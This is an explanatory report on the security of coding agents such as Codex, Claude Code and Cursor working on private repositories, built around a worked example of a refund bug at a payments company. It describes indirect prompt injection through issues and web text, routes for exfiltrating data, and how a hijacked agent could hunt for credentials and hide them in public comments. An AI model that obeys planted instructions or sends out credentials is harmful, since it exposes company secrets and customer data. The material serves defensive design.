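# Coding agents on private repositories and custom tasks: what they can reach and how it is secured

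## Coding agents, private code and benchmark tests: the background

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until a task is done. Earlier programming assistants only suggested the next line or function. Given a description of a bug, an agent can find the relevant files, change several of them, run the tests and try again if they fail. Companies now run such agents on private code, with working passwords and a live network connection, and some of the text the agents read comes from people outside the company. Public benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with fixed environments and automatic grading, test agents under quite different conditions. Whether results from one setting carry over to the other depends on how each kind of run works.

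*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding tools on six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the software may do without asking. At level 3 the agent runs commands instead of only proposing changes, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4 nobody approves the individual steps, and a flaw may already have reached shared systems by the time a person looks at the finished result. The level depends on how the agent is used, since the same agent can ask before every edit in one session and work unattended in the cloud in the next.

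### From issue to pull request

Suppose a company that processes card payments keeps its code and the code's history in a private repository, which only authorised people and programs can read. An automatic test of the refund calculation fails. Someone in customer support has already opened an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests, and pasted in a merchant's complaint that a refund was a cent short. A developer gives the issue to a coding agent and asks it to fix the failing test.

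The model can only take in and produce text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else, including assembling the model's input, running its tool calls and enforcing permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first adds a lot of text before the developer's request: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the file and network permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder. The model then replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

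Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the test suite, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. At the payments company, the error output might show that the test expected a refund of 10.00 and got 9.99. The agent opens the rounding code and finds that it relies on an outside developer's currency library, whose rounding changed in a recent update. It reads the library's release notes on the web, edits two lines and reruns the suite. A harder bug could take hundreds of tool calls.

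Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so the refund code and the error log are sent repeatedly to whichever server runs the model. When the conversation exceeds the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version.

What the tools can reach depends on the setup. Anthropic's documentation says of sessions in a developer's terminal, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes using credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system. The payments agent needs at least one, the token it uses to write to the repository. Suppose also that the refund tests call a card processor's test system, so a key for that system is stored in a settings file beside the code. Suppose too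 that someone once copied a sample of real transactions into the test data. The agent doesn't need to see the key's text or the customers' names to correct a rounding error, but both are in the folder where it works.

The company has also connected the agent to the issue tracker through an MCP server, which the agent uses to read the merchant's complaint. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to an outside tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced in November 2024.

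Approval and sandboxing both control what an agent's tool calls can do. Approval is the decision, by a rule, person or classifier, to let a proposed action run. A sandbox is an environment that technically limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. *Security*, Software Mansion's chapter on securing coding agents, points out that an agent barred from calling a particular download program can write a short script that does the same job. A sandbox without network access stops both. However, a sandbox may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, Codex applies its sandbox only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Mistakes can't always be undone, either. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but it can't reverse a change to a remote database.

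Once the tests pass, the agent saves its edits on a branch, a separate line of changes within the repository, and opens a pull request. A pull request proposes merging one branch into another. It gives colleagues a place to review the work before it enters the project, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Some products open the pull request at the start. When a developer assigns an issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's hosted coding agent, the agent immediately creates a branch and a draft pull request, then adds commits (saved sets of changes) as it works, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. It requests a review when it finishes, according to GitHub.

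The new branch also triggers the build pipeline, the automated jobs (often called CI/CD) that test and release code whenever a repository changes. At the payments company, the pipeline runs the full test suite on the agent's branch. After a reviewer merges the fix, the pipeline deploys the new version. To do this, it holds its own credentials, including some for the live payment system.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

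Nobody has attacked anything so far, but the run already contains two texts written by strangers, the merchant's complaint and the library's release notes. The model receives both in the same sequence of text as the developer's request. Codex labels parts of its input with roles that indicate how much weight each part should carry, but the labels work only if the model follows them. Jha and colleagues note that nothing in the context window enforces a separation between instructions and data.

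Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker adds instructions to the user's input or the system prompt, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a web page or document that the model reads. The payments company mostly has to worry about indirect injection, since its developer is honest but the complaint might contain planted instructions. Filtering out instructions is difficult because repositories are full of legitimate ones. An installation guide, for example, lists commands to run, and an agent that refused to follow any of them would be of little use.

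In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named three conditions that together can let injection lead to data theft: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate outward. An agent that meets all three, as in the payments run, can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it off.

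The private data here are the source code, the card processor's key and the old transactions. Software Mansion considers it usually impossible to remove a coding agent's access to private data, because the agent's job is to work on private material.

The untrusted content is the merchant's complaint and anything the currency library's developer supplies, including the release notes. Keeping the repository private does not keep such text out, because an outsider can still write to customer support, and an employee then pastes the message into an issue.

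The data can leave through the network connection the agent used to read the release notes. Willison observes that any tool that can make a web request will do, even one that only loads an image, because the request can carry data to the server that receives it. The pull request is a less likely route here because only colleagues can see it, but in other setups it is the obvious one. Willison gives the example of a GitHub MCP server that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public issues (which an attacker might have filed), access private repositories and create pull requests.

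Willison recommends removing one of them and has since argued that outward communication is generally the easiest to cut. Software Mansion agrees that agents need limits but calls preventing outward communication "surprisingly impractical" because so many ordinary actions can carry data. The disagreement is partly about what the agent needs. An agent can fix a rounding error without the web if the library is already installed, but to upgrade the library it has to fetch the newer version from somewhere.

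Meeting the three conditions makes theft possible but does not determine how often attempts succeed. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 injection attempts against three Claude models succeeded. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions before they take effect. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and could not see how any such classifier would catch a malicious package that the agent installs as a seemingly normal part of running tests.

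### Custom tasks and public benchmarks

Repairing the refund test is a custom task, a job an organisation sets from its own work rather than from a published benchmark. Custom tasks include everyday production work. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* suggests using the agent for bug fixes, small features, better test coverage, documentation, and "nice to have" issues that would otherwise sit in a backlog. A company can also set the agent to start automatically, on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue. At the payments company, the agent might then read the merchant's complaint before any developer does.

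An organisation can also turn such work into a private test set for the agents. To find out whether a newer model would have fixed the refund bug, the company saves the repository as it stood before the repair, writes down the request and keeps the refund test as the check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those recorded in the bug tracker and the support queue. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the logic that scores it is a grader. One trial is not enough, because a model's output varies between runs. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Changing either the model or its harness can change the score. The card processor's key and the old transactions also go into the test set unless someone removes them from the saved repository.

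Public benchmarks are built in much the same way from public code. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems from issues and matching pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used for grading. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterward, which checks that the change didn't break something else. The model sees neither set, and it solves the problem only if every test passes.

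Scores on these benchmarks have risen fast. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had screened, was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. On the public part of a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of that benchmark too, after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a newer test.

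Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each of its 89 tasks consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a worked solution. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, which the tester can create for each run and delete afterwards. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses the same format for longer jobs. Its containers hold all the code, data and tools the task requires, and the instruction is the only specification the agent sees. The setup in *MetaPI* (2026) gives the agent a single tool, a command line with a limit of 120 seconds per command. The harness copies the tests into the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them. The reward is 1 if the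 tests pass and 0 otherwise.

| | Typical public benchmark run | The payments run |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Public, or written for the test | Private, with its history |
| Environment | A throwaway container | A working setup with links to other company systems |
| Valuable contents | None | A repository token, the card processor's key, old transactions |
| Text the agent reads | A fixed instruction and fixed files | An issue with a merchant's complaint, release notes from the web |
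| Grading | Fixed tests, pass or fail | The pipeline's tests, then a reviewer's judgement |
| Afterwards | The tester discards the container | The change goes into a live payment system |

Some benchmarks include private code or prompt injection. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* has a private subset drawn from startup partners' proprietary code, graded by the same kind of fixed tests as the public part. *MetaPI* turns existing agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection. For Terminal-Bench, it places the injection in third-party text, in files that the agent has to read to do its task.

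## Where the agent runs: a developer's machine, a vendor's cloud or the build pipeline

The payments agent can run on the developer's own machine, a temporary machine that the agent's vendor hosts, or a machine in the company's build pipeline. The choice determines how the agent gets the code, whose name it acts under, which credentials are nearby, what network connection it has and where its changes end up. Vendors often change their defaults, so it matters which month a description dates from.

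### On a developer's machine

On a developer's machine, the agent starts in the folder that holds the developer's working copy of the repository and edits the files in place. According to makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, Claude Code by default runs its commands as the user who started it. On a typical laptop, that gives it access to other projects, the keys that log in to servers and the passwords for cloud services. The agent has no account of its own, so if it pushes a branch, it uses the developer's login.

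Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, limits this with two separate settings, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes as of June 2026. The sandbox mode controls where a command can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy controls when Codex must stop and ask for approval. The narrowest sandbox mode is read-only. The next, workspace-write, lets commands change files in the current folder and in temporary folders. The widest removes the sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts.

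For a folder under version control, Codex's recommended setting is the workspace-write sandbox with the approval policy "on-request". The agent can then edit files and run tests there without asking, but it asks before writing elsewhere or using the network. A user can also keep workspace-write and set the policy to "never". The same sandbox limits still apply, but the agent can't ask for exceptions, so it has to work without any command the sandbox blocks. Setting the policy to "never" is risky when there is no sandbox.

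Some paths inside the writable folder stay read-only, including the .git directory, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history and settings. Committing writes to that directory, so the agent can't commit without leaving the sandbox.

Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains and returns stored results instead of live pages, so an agent can read text from the web even when its commands have no network access. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to planted instructions but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

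OpenAI reworked several of these settings during 2026. At the end of August, Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI had retired the "untrusted" approval policy and removed "full-auto", a shortcut that many scripts used to run Codex without prompts. A newer system of permission profiles was in beta in July, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. A profile combines file and network rules under one name and can block reading as well as writing. It can, for example, block access to every file whose name ends in .env, since these files often hold keys. Profiles don't combine with the older settings. Unless an administrator has imposed a list of allowed profiles, a single old sandbox setting in any loaded configuration file makes Codex use the old system, so a forgotten line could disable a profile that a company relies on to hide its keys.

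Claude Code also separates permission modes from a sandbox, as Anthropic explained in November 2026. In manual mode, the user must approve most edits, commands and network requests. Since August 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)).

Unlike Codex, Claude Code leaves the sandbox off until someone turns it on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026, says that sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working folder and can't reach a network address until the developer approves it. But they can read nearly the whole computer, including the standard folders for server keys and Amazon cloud credentials, unless someone lists those folders as off limits. Anthropic has argued that a sandbox needs both file and network limits,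 because without network limits a compromised agent could send off the server keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Since sandboxed commands can read those keys by default, only the network limit prevents a compromised agent from sending them off.

The sandbox also covers only commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run inside the harness, where permission rules govern them (Anthropic). According to University of Vermont guidance from August 2026, blocking a path in the sandbox's file settings does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, so an administrator who wants to hide a file also needs a permission rule.

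If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing. Anthropic offers companies a setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

### In a vendor's cloud

A cloud run puts a copy of the repository on a temporary machine that the vendor controls. The developer's other projects and keys stay on the laptop. But the developer's company has to give the vendor access to the repository, typically by connecting a GitHub account, and supply anything else the job needs. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code have different defaults for network access and secrets.

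#### Codex: setup first, then an offline agent

OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, as of June 2026, describes a task that runs in two phases. Codex first creates a container, checks out the chosen branch and runs a setup script that installs libraries and tools. The script has internet access and can use secrets from the environment's settings, such as a password for a private package registry. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts the internet connection before the agent starts. When the agent finishes, Codex shows the changes, and the developer can turn them into a pull request.

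The order provides the protection because a setup script is fixed code that the company chose in advance, while an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads. The secrets and the connection are gone before the agent opens an issue with a planted instruction.

The protection does not cover ordinary environment variables, the named values that programs receive when they start. These last for the whole task, so the agent can reach a key stored in one. A secret that a setup script writes to a file also remains after setup. Codex reuses prepared containers for up to 12 hours and, on Business and Enterprise plans, shares them among everyone with access to the environment, so such a file could appear in a colleague's run. Setup has access to both the secrets and the network, so a malicious library that runs code during installation could steal the secrets before the agent starts.

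A company that turns on internet access for the agent can restrict it to a list of domains. It can also allow only the types of request meant for fetching data (OpenAI's *Agent internet access*). These requests can still carry data out, as Willison noted, so most of the protection comes from the list of domains.

#### Cursor: a developer's access without the developer

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, advises customers in *Cloud Environment Setup* to give the agent the same repositories, tools, secrets and network access that a developer would use, on the grounds that an agent can't finish its job if it can't run tests or reach services.

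The defaults fit that advice. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, as of September 2026, its cloud agents have internet access and run every terminal command automatically, whereas the agent in the editor needs approval for each command. Cursor warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make a cloud agent upload code to a malicious site. The cloud agents run on isolated virtual machines (simulated computers that share hardware with others) and reach the code through a GitHub app that the customer gives read and write access. They sign their commits with a Cursor key, so colleagues can see where a change came from.

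Customers can store a secret in three ways:

- An environment variable is fully visible to the agent. Cursor recommends it for harmless settings such as public addresses.
- A runtime secret is also loaded as an environment variable, but Cursor replaces its value with a placeholder in tool results, transcripts and commits.
- A build secret is available only while Cursor builds the machine's software image, and never to the running agent.

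A runtime secret protects better against accidents than against attacks. The value doesn't appear in the model's input, and the agent can't easily paste it into a commit. But the value is still on the machine, and a program the agent runs can read it and send it somewhere without printing it.

Cursor's three network modes let agents reach any address, a default list plus the customer's additions, or only the customer's list. Even in the last mode, agents can still reach Cursor's services and the code-hosting sites. A team can set a default, but an individual's setting takes precedence unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan locks it. For cloud accounts and internal services, Cursor recommends short-lived identity tokens over stored keys, which limits how long a stolen credential is useful.

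#### Claude Code: a list of allowed domains

As of late November 2026, Anthropic gives each cloud session a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository. If a developer starts the session from a terminal and Anthropic's GitHub app isn't installed on the repository, Claude Code uploads the local copy instead, normally with the history of all branches and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain credentials, but still uploads the committed versions of those files (Anthropic).

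The default network setting allows more than a hundred domains, including package registries, code-hosting sites and the large cloud providers. The list includes every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can rent storage. Cursor warns its own customers against allowing even Amazon's file storage in a single region, because an agent hijacked by prompt injection could send data there. Anthropic routes the traffic through a proxy that screens for malicious requests, but a company with sensitive code still has good reason to replace the default list with its own short one.

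Some traffic bypasses the list. GitHub operations use a separate proxy, and connections to MCP servers that a user has enabled go through Anthropic's servers. Even with network access switched off, the session must connect to Anthropic because the model runs there, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave through that connection.

Anthropic's handling of credentials is the most distinctive part. The user's GitHub token never enters the virtual machine. The machine holds a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the real token after a request leaves the machine. Customers can protect other keys in the same way by storing each one as a "network secret" and listing the sites it belongs to. The proxy adds the key to requests for those sites, so the agent can use it but can't read it. This feature is new. Anthropic had no secrets store as of the July 2026 version of *Configure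 cloud environments*, which told customers to keep credentials out of the settings.

Another change loosened a restriction. In July, the GitHub proxy accepted pushes only to the session's current branch. The November documentation no longer includes this limit, and Anthropic tells customers to protect important branches with GitHub's own rules. A company that approved the product in July would have to add those rules itself.

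The proxy limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to a session, but restricting Anthropic's GitHub app may not limit which repositories a developer can attach. In a test for Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a developer restricted the app to four repositories and could still start sessions on others.

The agent also acts in the user's name. If someone asks Claude to look after a pull request, it may reply to reviewers from that person's GitHub account, with a label showing that Claude Code wrote the reply. Anthropic warns that some repositories run automation whenever a comment appears, so a reply could trigger a deployment.

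Companies can host these sessions on their own machines instead. They then have to arrange isolation, network limits and Git credentials themselves, and network secrets aren't available.

### In the build pipeline

An agent in the build pipeline can start without a person launching it. On GitHub, the pipeline usually runs on GitHub Actions. An Actions job is a series of steps on one machine, called a runner. The job downloads the code, installs what it needs, runs the tests and perhaps publishes the result. Its access comes from a token that GitHub issues for the job and any secrets the company has given it.

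According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, everything in an ordinary job belongs to a single trust domain, so the parts have no protection from one another. Every process on the machine can see the tokens and keys in environment variables and configuration files, and any step can contact any address. GitHub regards this as a feature for conventional automation because it lets tools from different authors work together quickly. The steps are programs that the company selected, and they do the same thing each time.

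An agent breaks that assumption because it decides what to do while it runs, partly based on text from outsiders. GitHub describes how an agent compromised by prompt injection, if it has command-line access, could search configuration files, server keys, records of running processes and workflow logs for credentials. It could then upload them or hide them in a public issue, pull request or comment.

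The simplest way to put an agent in the pipeline is to run a command-line tool such as Codex or Claude Code as one more step. For Codex, OpenAI suggests the read-only sandbox with the "never" approval policy. Recent versions of Claude Code start unattended runs in manual mode and deny any action that needs approval and hasn't received it in advance (Anthropic). They also skip the prompt that normally appears about whether to trust a new codebase (Anthropic). These settings restrict the agent but don't change the rest of the job, so an agent that can only read may still read a key that an earlier step left in a file.

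GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running agents on top of Actions. GitHub designed it assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. A team describes the workflow it wants, and a compiler turns the description into an Actions job with explicit permissions, outputs and network rules. The job runs on one virtual machine, but the parts that hold credentials run in separate containers from the agent.

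Suppose the agent has to repair a bug and propose the change:

1. The agent starts in its own container. It can see the runner's files, so the compilers and tools that the job installed still work, but mostly in read-only form, and empty folders cover selected paths.
2. To think, the agent calls its model through a proxy in another container. The proxy holds the token for the model, and the agent never receives it.
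3. To read the issue, it goes through an MCP gateway, which starts the MCP servers and alone holds their credentials. The agent's access to GitHub is read-only.
4. To fetch anything from the internet, it has to pass a firewall with a list of allowed addresses.
5. To propose a pull request, it submits the request to a special MCP server, which only stores it.
6. After the agent has stopped, fixed programs check the stored requests. They discard types of change that the team hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web links. Whatever passes goes to GitHub.

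The firewall, the gateway and the proxy keep logs, so the company can reconstruct what happened.

The last two steps guard against harm that an agent could do even without access to secrets, such as flooding a repository with pointless issues or posting offensive links. Every write is delayed until the agent has exited, so the checks run before any misbehaviour can take effect on GitHub. Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, writes to GitHub from the start of its run.

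GitHub concedes that keeping secrets from the agent makes it somewhat less useful. Coding requires compilers, scripts and much of the repository, so the agent's container exposes much of the runner's disk. Output checks can detect text shaped like an access token, but they have no obvious way to detect that a paragraph in a permitted comment comes from confidential source code.

The trust domain also depends on the runner. GitHub can supply a new virtual machine for each job, or a company can use its own machine, called a self-hosted runner. On a self-hosted runner, the trust domain of an ordinary job includes whatever the machine stores or can reach on the company's internal network. If the company doesn't wipe the machine between jobs, the trust domain also includes whatever earlier jobs left behind.

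### The refund fix in each setting

| | How the code arrives | Identity | Credentials the agent can reach | Network by default | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, June 2026 | Already in the folder | The developer's | Any in files that commands can read | Off for commands, with web search from an index | Edits in the folder |
| Claude Code on a laptop, November 2026 | Already in the folder | The developer's | Any the developer can read | The developer's connection, subject to approval | Edits in the folder |
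| Codex cloud, June 2026 | Checkout into a container | The connected GitHub account | Environment variables, but no secrets after setup | Off after setup | A list of changes, then a pull request |
| Cursor cloud agents, September 2026 | Clone onto a virtual machine | Cursor's GitHub app | Environment variables and runtime secrets | Open | Signed commits and a pull request |
| Claude Code cloud, November 2026 | Clone or upload | The user's GitHub connection | Environment variables and a limited GitHub credential | List of allowed domains | A pushed branch and a pull request |
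| Ordinary Actions job | Checkout by the job | The job's token | Everything the job holds | Open | Whatever the token permits |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Checkout on the runner | Tokens outside the agent's container | None of the job's tokens | Firewall with a list of allowed addresses | Stored requests, checked after the run |

On the developer's laptop, Codex finds the rounding code and edits it without asking. The refund test then tries to contact the card processor's test system, but the sandbox blocks it and Codex asks the developer for approval. Claude Code in auto mode would send the same command to its classifier instead. Once the developer or the classifier approves the command, the test reads the processor's key from the settings file and passes. The developer reviews the two changed lines and pushes them.

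In Codex's cloud, the setup script installs the currency library while the environment still has a network connection. When the agent later runs the refund test, the test can't reach the payment processor, so it fails whether or not the rounding is right. The company can allow the processor's domain or have the agent rely on tests that need no network. Cursor's agent completes the whole job without pausing, but it would also follow a link in the merchant's complaint without pausing. Claude Code can download the library but can't reach the processor until the company adds its domain.

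The processor's key is in a settings file in the repository, so it arrives with the clone and none of the vendors' secret stores protects it. The company first has to remove the key from the code and, since the history still contains it, ask the processor for a new one. If the company stores the new key as a Codex secret, Codex removes it before the agent runs the test, so the test can't use it. A Cursor runtime secret works in the test, but a malicious command could copy it. A network secret in Claude Code works if the test can send its request without the key and let the proxy add it. A prompt-injected agent could then make unwanted requests to the processor's test system, but it couldn't take the key anywhere else.

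In the pipeline, the risk depends mainly on which job the agent runs in. If the company adds it to the existing job, the agent shares a machine with the credentials for the live payment system. Running it in a separate job without those credentials removes the worst of that risk, even with no special architecture. With Agentic Workflows, the firewall has to allow the processor's domain, and the pull request appears only after the checks. In every one of these settings, the agent can read the old transactions in the test data, which a secret store doesn't protect because they aren't credentials.

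## Data and credentials within reach, and the copies that remain

The payments agent needs the rounding code, the failing test and the library's release notes to fix the refund, but it can read far more. Some of the extra material gives access to other systems, and a run can leave copies of the material in places where the company can't easily delete them.

### What a run can read

| Material | Where the agent finds it | At the payments company |
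|---|---|---|
| Source code | The working folder | All the payment code, including parts unrelated to refunds |
| History | The .git directory | Earlier versions, including files that someone later deleted |
| Settings and .env files | Beside the code | The card processor's test key |
| Environment variables | Any program the agent starts | A password for a test database |
| Server and cloud keys | The developer's home folder | Logins for the company's servers and cloud account |
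| MCP tokens | Configuration files | Access to the issue tracker |
| Pipeline tokens | The runner | Credentials for the live payment system |
| Test data | The repository | Old transactions with customers' names |
| Internal documents | Trackers, wikis and chat, through MCP servers | Complaints, and whatever colleagues pasted beside them |

No single run reaches all of this. The home folder is exposed when the agent runs on a laptop, and the pipeline tokens when it runs in the pipeline. The code, the history and the test data are exposed in both cases, and anywhere else the repository is copied, because they are part of it.

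Private repositories seem to hold more credentials than public ones. GitGuardian (2025), a company that sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, found at least one plaintext secret in 35% of the private repositories it scanned. Keys for Amazon's cloud appeared in 8.17% of private repositories and 1.45% of public ones, while generic passwords appeared in 24.1% and 8.94%, respectively. Developers may take less care with code they don't expect outsiders to see. Secrets managers, which store credentials centrally and supply them to programs, don't fully solve the problem. Among 2,584 repositories that used one, 5.1% still leaked a secret, slightly more than the 4.6% average for GitHub, partly because people copied secrets from the manager into code.

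Teams usually keep .env files out of the repository by listing them in a .gitignore file. A fresh clone in a vendor's cloud therefore lacks them, but an agent on a developer's laptop works in the folder that contains them. A developer who runs several agents at once may give each its own worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository. Git doesn't normally copy ignored files into a worktree, so tests that need a key fail there. Anthropic's documentation includes an example configuration that copies .env files and a file of API credentials into every worktree Claude creates. This makes the tests work but adds another copy of each key for every agent.

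Sandboxes often don't restrict reading. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Codex's workspace-write mode broadly allows reads, much as Claude Code's sandbox does by default, so both agents can still read the keys in the home folder.

MCP servers add their own tokens. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that keeps credentials in plain text on the user's machine. The agent may be able to read those files, and so may an attacker who exploits a flaw in an unrelated program, or other people with accounts on the same server. A backup tool may also copy the files to cloud storage.

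The documents behind those servers can contain credentials too. GitGuardian found them in 6.1% of tickets in the issue tracker Jira and in 2.4% of channels in the workplace chat program Slack. At the Jira rate, an agent that searched 50 old tickets for similar refund complaints would come across about three containing credentials.

### What each credential opens

A credential extends the agent's reach to everything it opens, and some of what it opens may hold further credentials.

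Suppose the payments company has 40 private repositories, and the agent's token can read and write all of them. If GitGuardian's shares held for this company, about 14 of the 40 would contain a plaintext secret and about three would contain an Amazon cloud key. If one of those keys were in the repository with the deployment scripts, and gave access to the cloud account that stores nightly backups of the customer database, an agent assigned to fix a rounding bug could find the key and use it to reach every customer's records. Nobody would have decided to give the agent that access, and a list of its permissions would show only a GitHub token.

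If the token covers only the refund repository, the agent can't reach the other 39 repositories or the cloud key. It still has the full history of the refund code, the old transactions, and the processor's key, which gives access to the processor's test system.

The agent also still has write access. When the pipeline tests the agent's branch, code that the agent wrote runs on the pipeline's machine. If the company tests and deploys in the same job, that machine holds the credentials for the live payment system, so the agent's code can reach them despite the narrow token. Splitting testing and deployment into separate jobs prevents this. On a laptop, the developer's own GitHub login key is another way around the narrow token, since it is probably in the home folder and probably opens all 40 repositories.

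GitGuardian reported in March 2025 that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked. A security leader at a large American company told GitGuardian that some of its credentials had not changed for years. A key that someone deleted from the refund code two years ago may therefore be as useful to an attacker as the one in today's settings file.

### Tokens in MCP configuration files

Real credentials are often as broad and long-lived as the first token in that example. In September 2026 the security company Hush published a study of about 82,000 MCP configuration files, which Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* summarises. These files tell an agent which MCP servers to use and how to log in to them. Teams have good reason to commit them, because everyone on the project then gets the same tools.

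Hush searched public GitHub repositories for the file names that the major coding agents use. It sorted the credential slots in those files (the environment values and authentication headers where a login goes) by how each gets its value. A slot can refer to an environment variable or a secrets manager, have the program ask the user, contain a placeholder, or be empty. In 12% of slots, the credential itself was written in the file.

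To tell real credentials from harmless text, the researchers checked for the known formats of particular providers' keys. When a value matched none of them, they used its length, name and Shannon entropy. Entropy measures how varied a string is: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A single repeated letter scores 0 bits per character, and a string that uses 16 characters equally often scores 4. Random keys score high, but passwords that people make up often don't. Of the hardcoded credentials, 55% had no format that identified a vendor, including opaque tokens for companies' internal MCP servers, which made up 31% of the total.

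Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of those with a defined expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. Taking all the hardcoded credentials together, 24% were of types that are both broad and permanent by design. (Multiplying the first two shares would give 42%, but they cover different subsets.)

Hush also checked the history of 7,681 files that contained credentials, looking at up to seven versions of each. In 243 of the files, about 3%, someone had removed a secret from the current version but left it in an earlier one. These secrets stay exposed until someone replaces them at the provider.

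GitHub's code search covers only default branches, leaves out forks (copies of a repository under another account) and caps the results of each query. Hush therefore treats its figures as lower bounds. This is convincing for the number of exposed credentials, but it is less clear whether a complete search would raise or lower the 12% share.

### How an approved command becomes a stored password

Someone chose to put the credentials in the MCP files. Claude Code could also store a credential as a side effect when a user approved a command.

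Suppose Claude proposes a command that queries the card processor's test system, with the key typed into the command. The developer has already approved a dozen commands that morning and picks "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves a rule in .claude/settings.local.json, in the project folder, so that it can skip the question next time. If the rule records the exact command, it also records the key, and the developer may never look at that copy. Anthropic's *settings reference* distinguishes this local file from the project settings, the user's general settings and those that an organisation deploys.

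Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git by excluding it in the developer's personal Git settings rather than in the project's .gitignore. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, that exclusion fails if somebody clones the project on another machine, later turns an ordinary folder into a repository, or has already committed the file.

Apiiro, another security company, searched public GitHub for the file in the first three days of November 2026. According to iTnews, it found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third gave direct access to a database. Apiiro counted 379 database passwords, 122 powerful keys for the database service Supabase, 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for code-hosting and package sites, and 23 Amazon keys.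 When it added older versions of the file, the settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

Most of the files belonged to individuals, but 63 organisations were affected too. One had exposed the owner's password for a medical-records database.

Scanning tools missed many of the secrets. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while 215 were flagged by neither. According to Cybernews, scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string. A password typed into a database command can be an ordinary word. A company that relies on scanning to catch secrets its agents save will probably miss some database passwords, which are among the most common secrets in these files.

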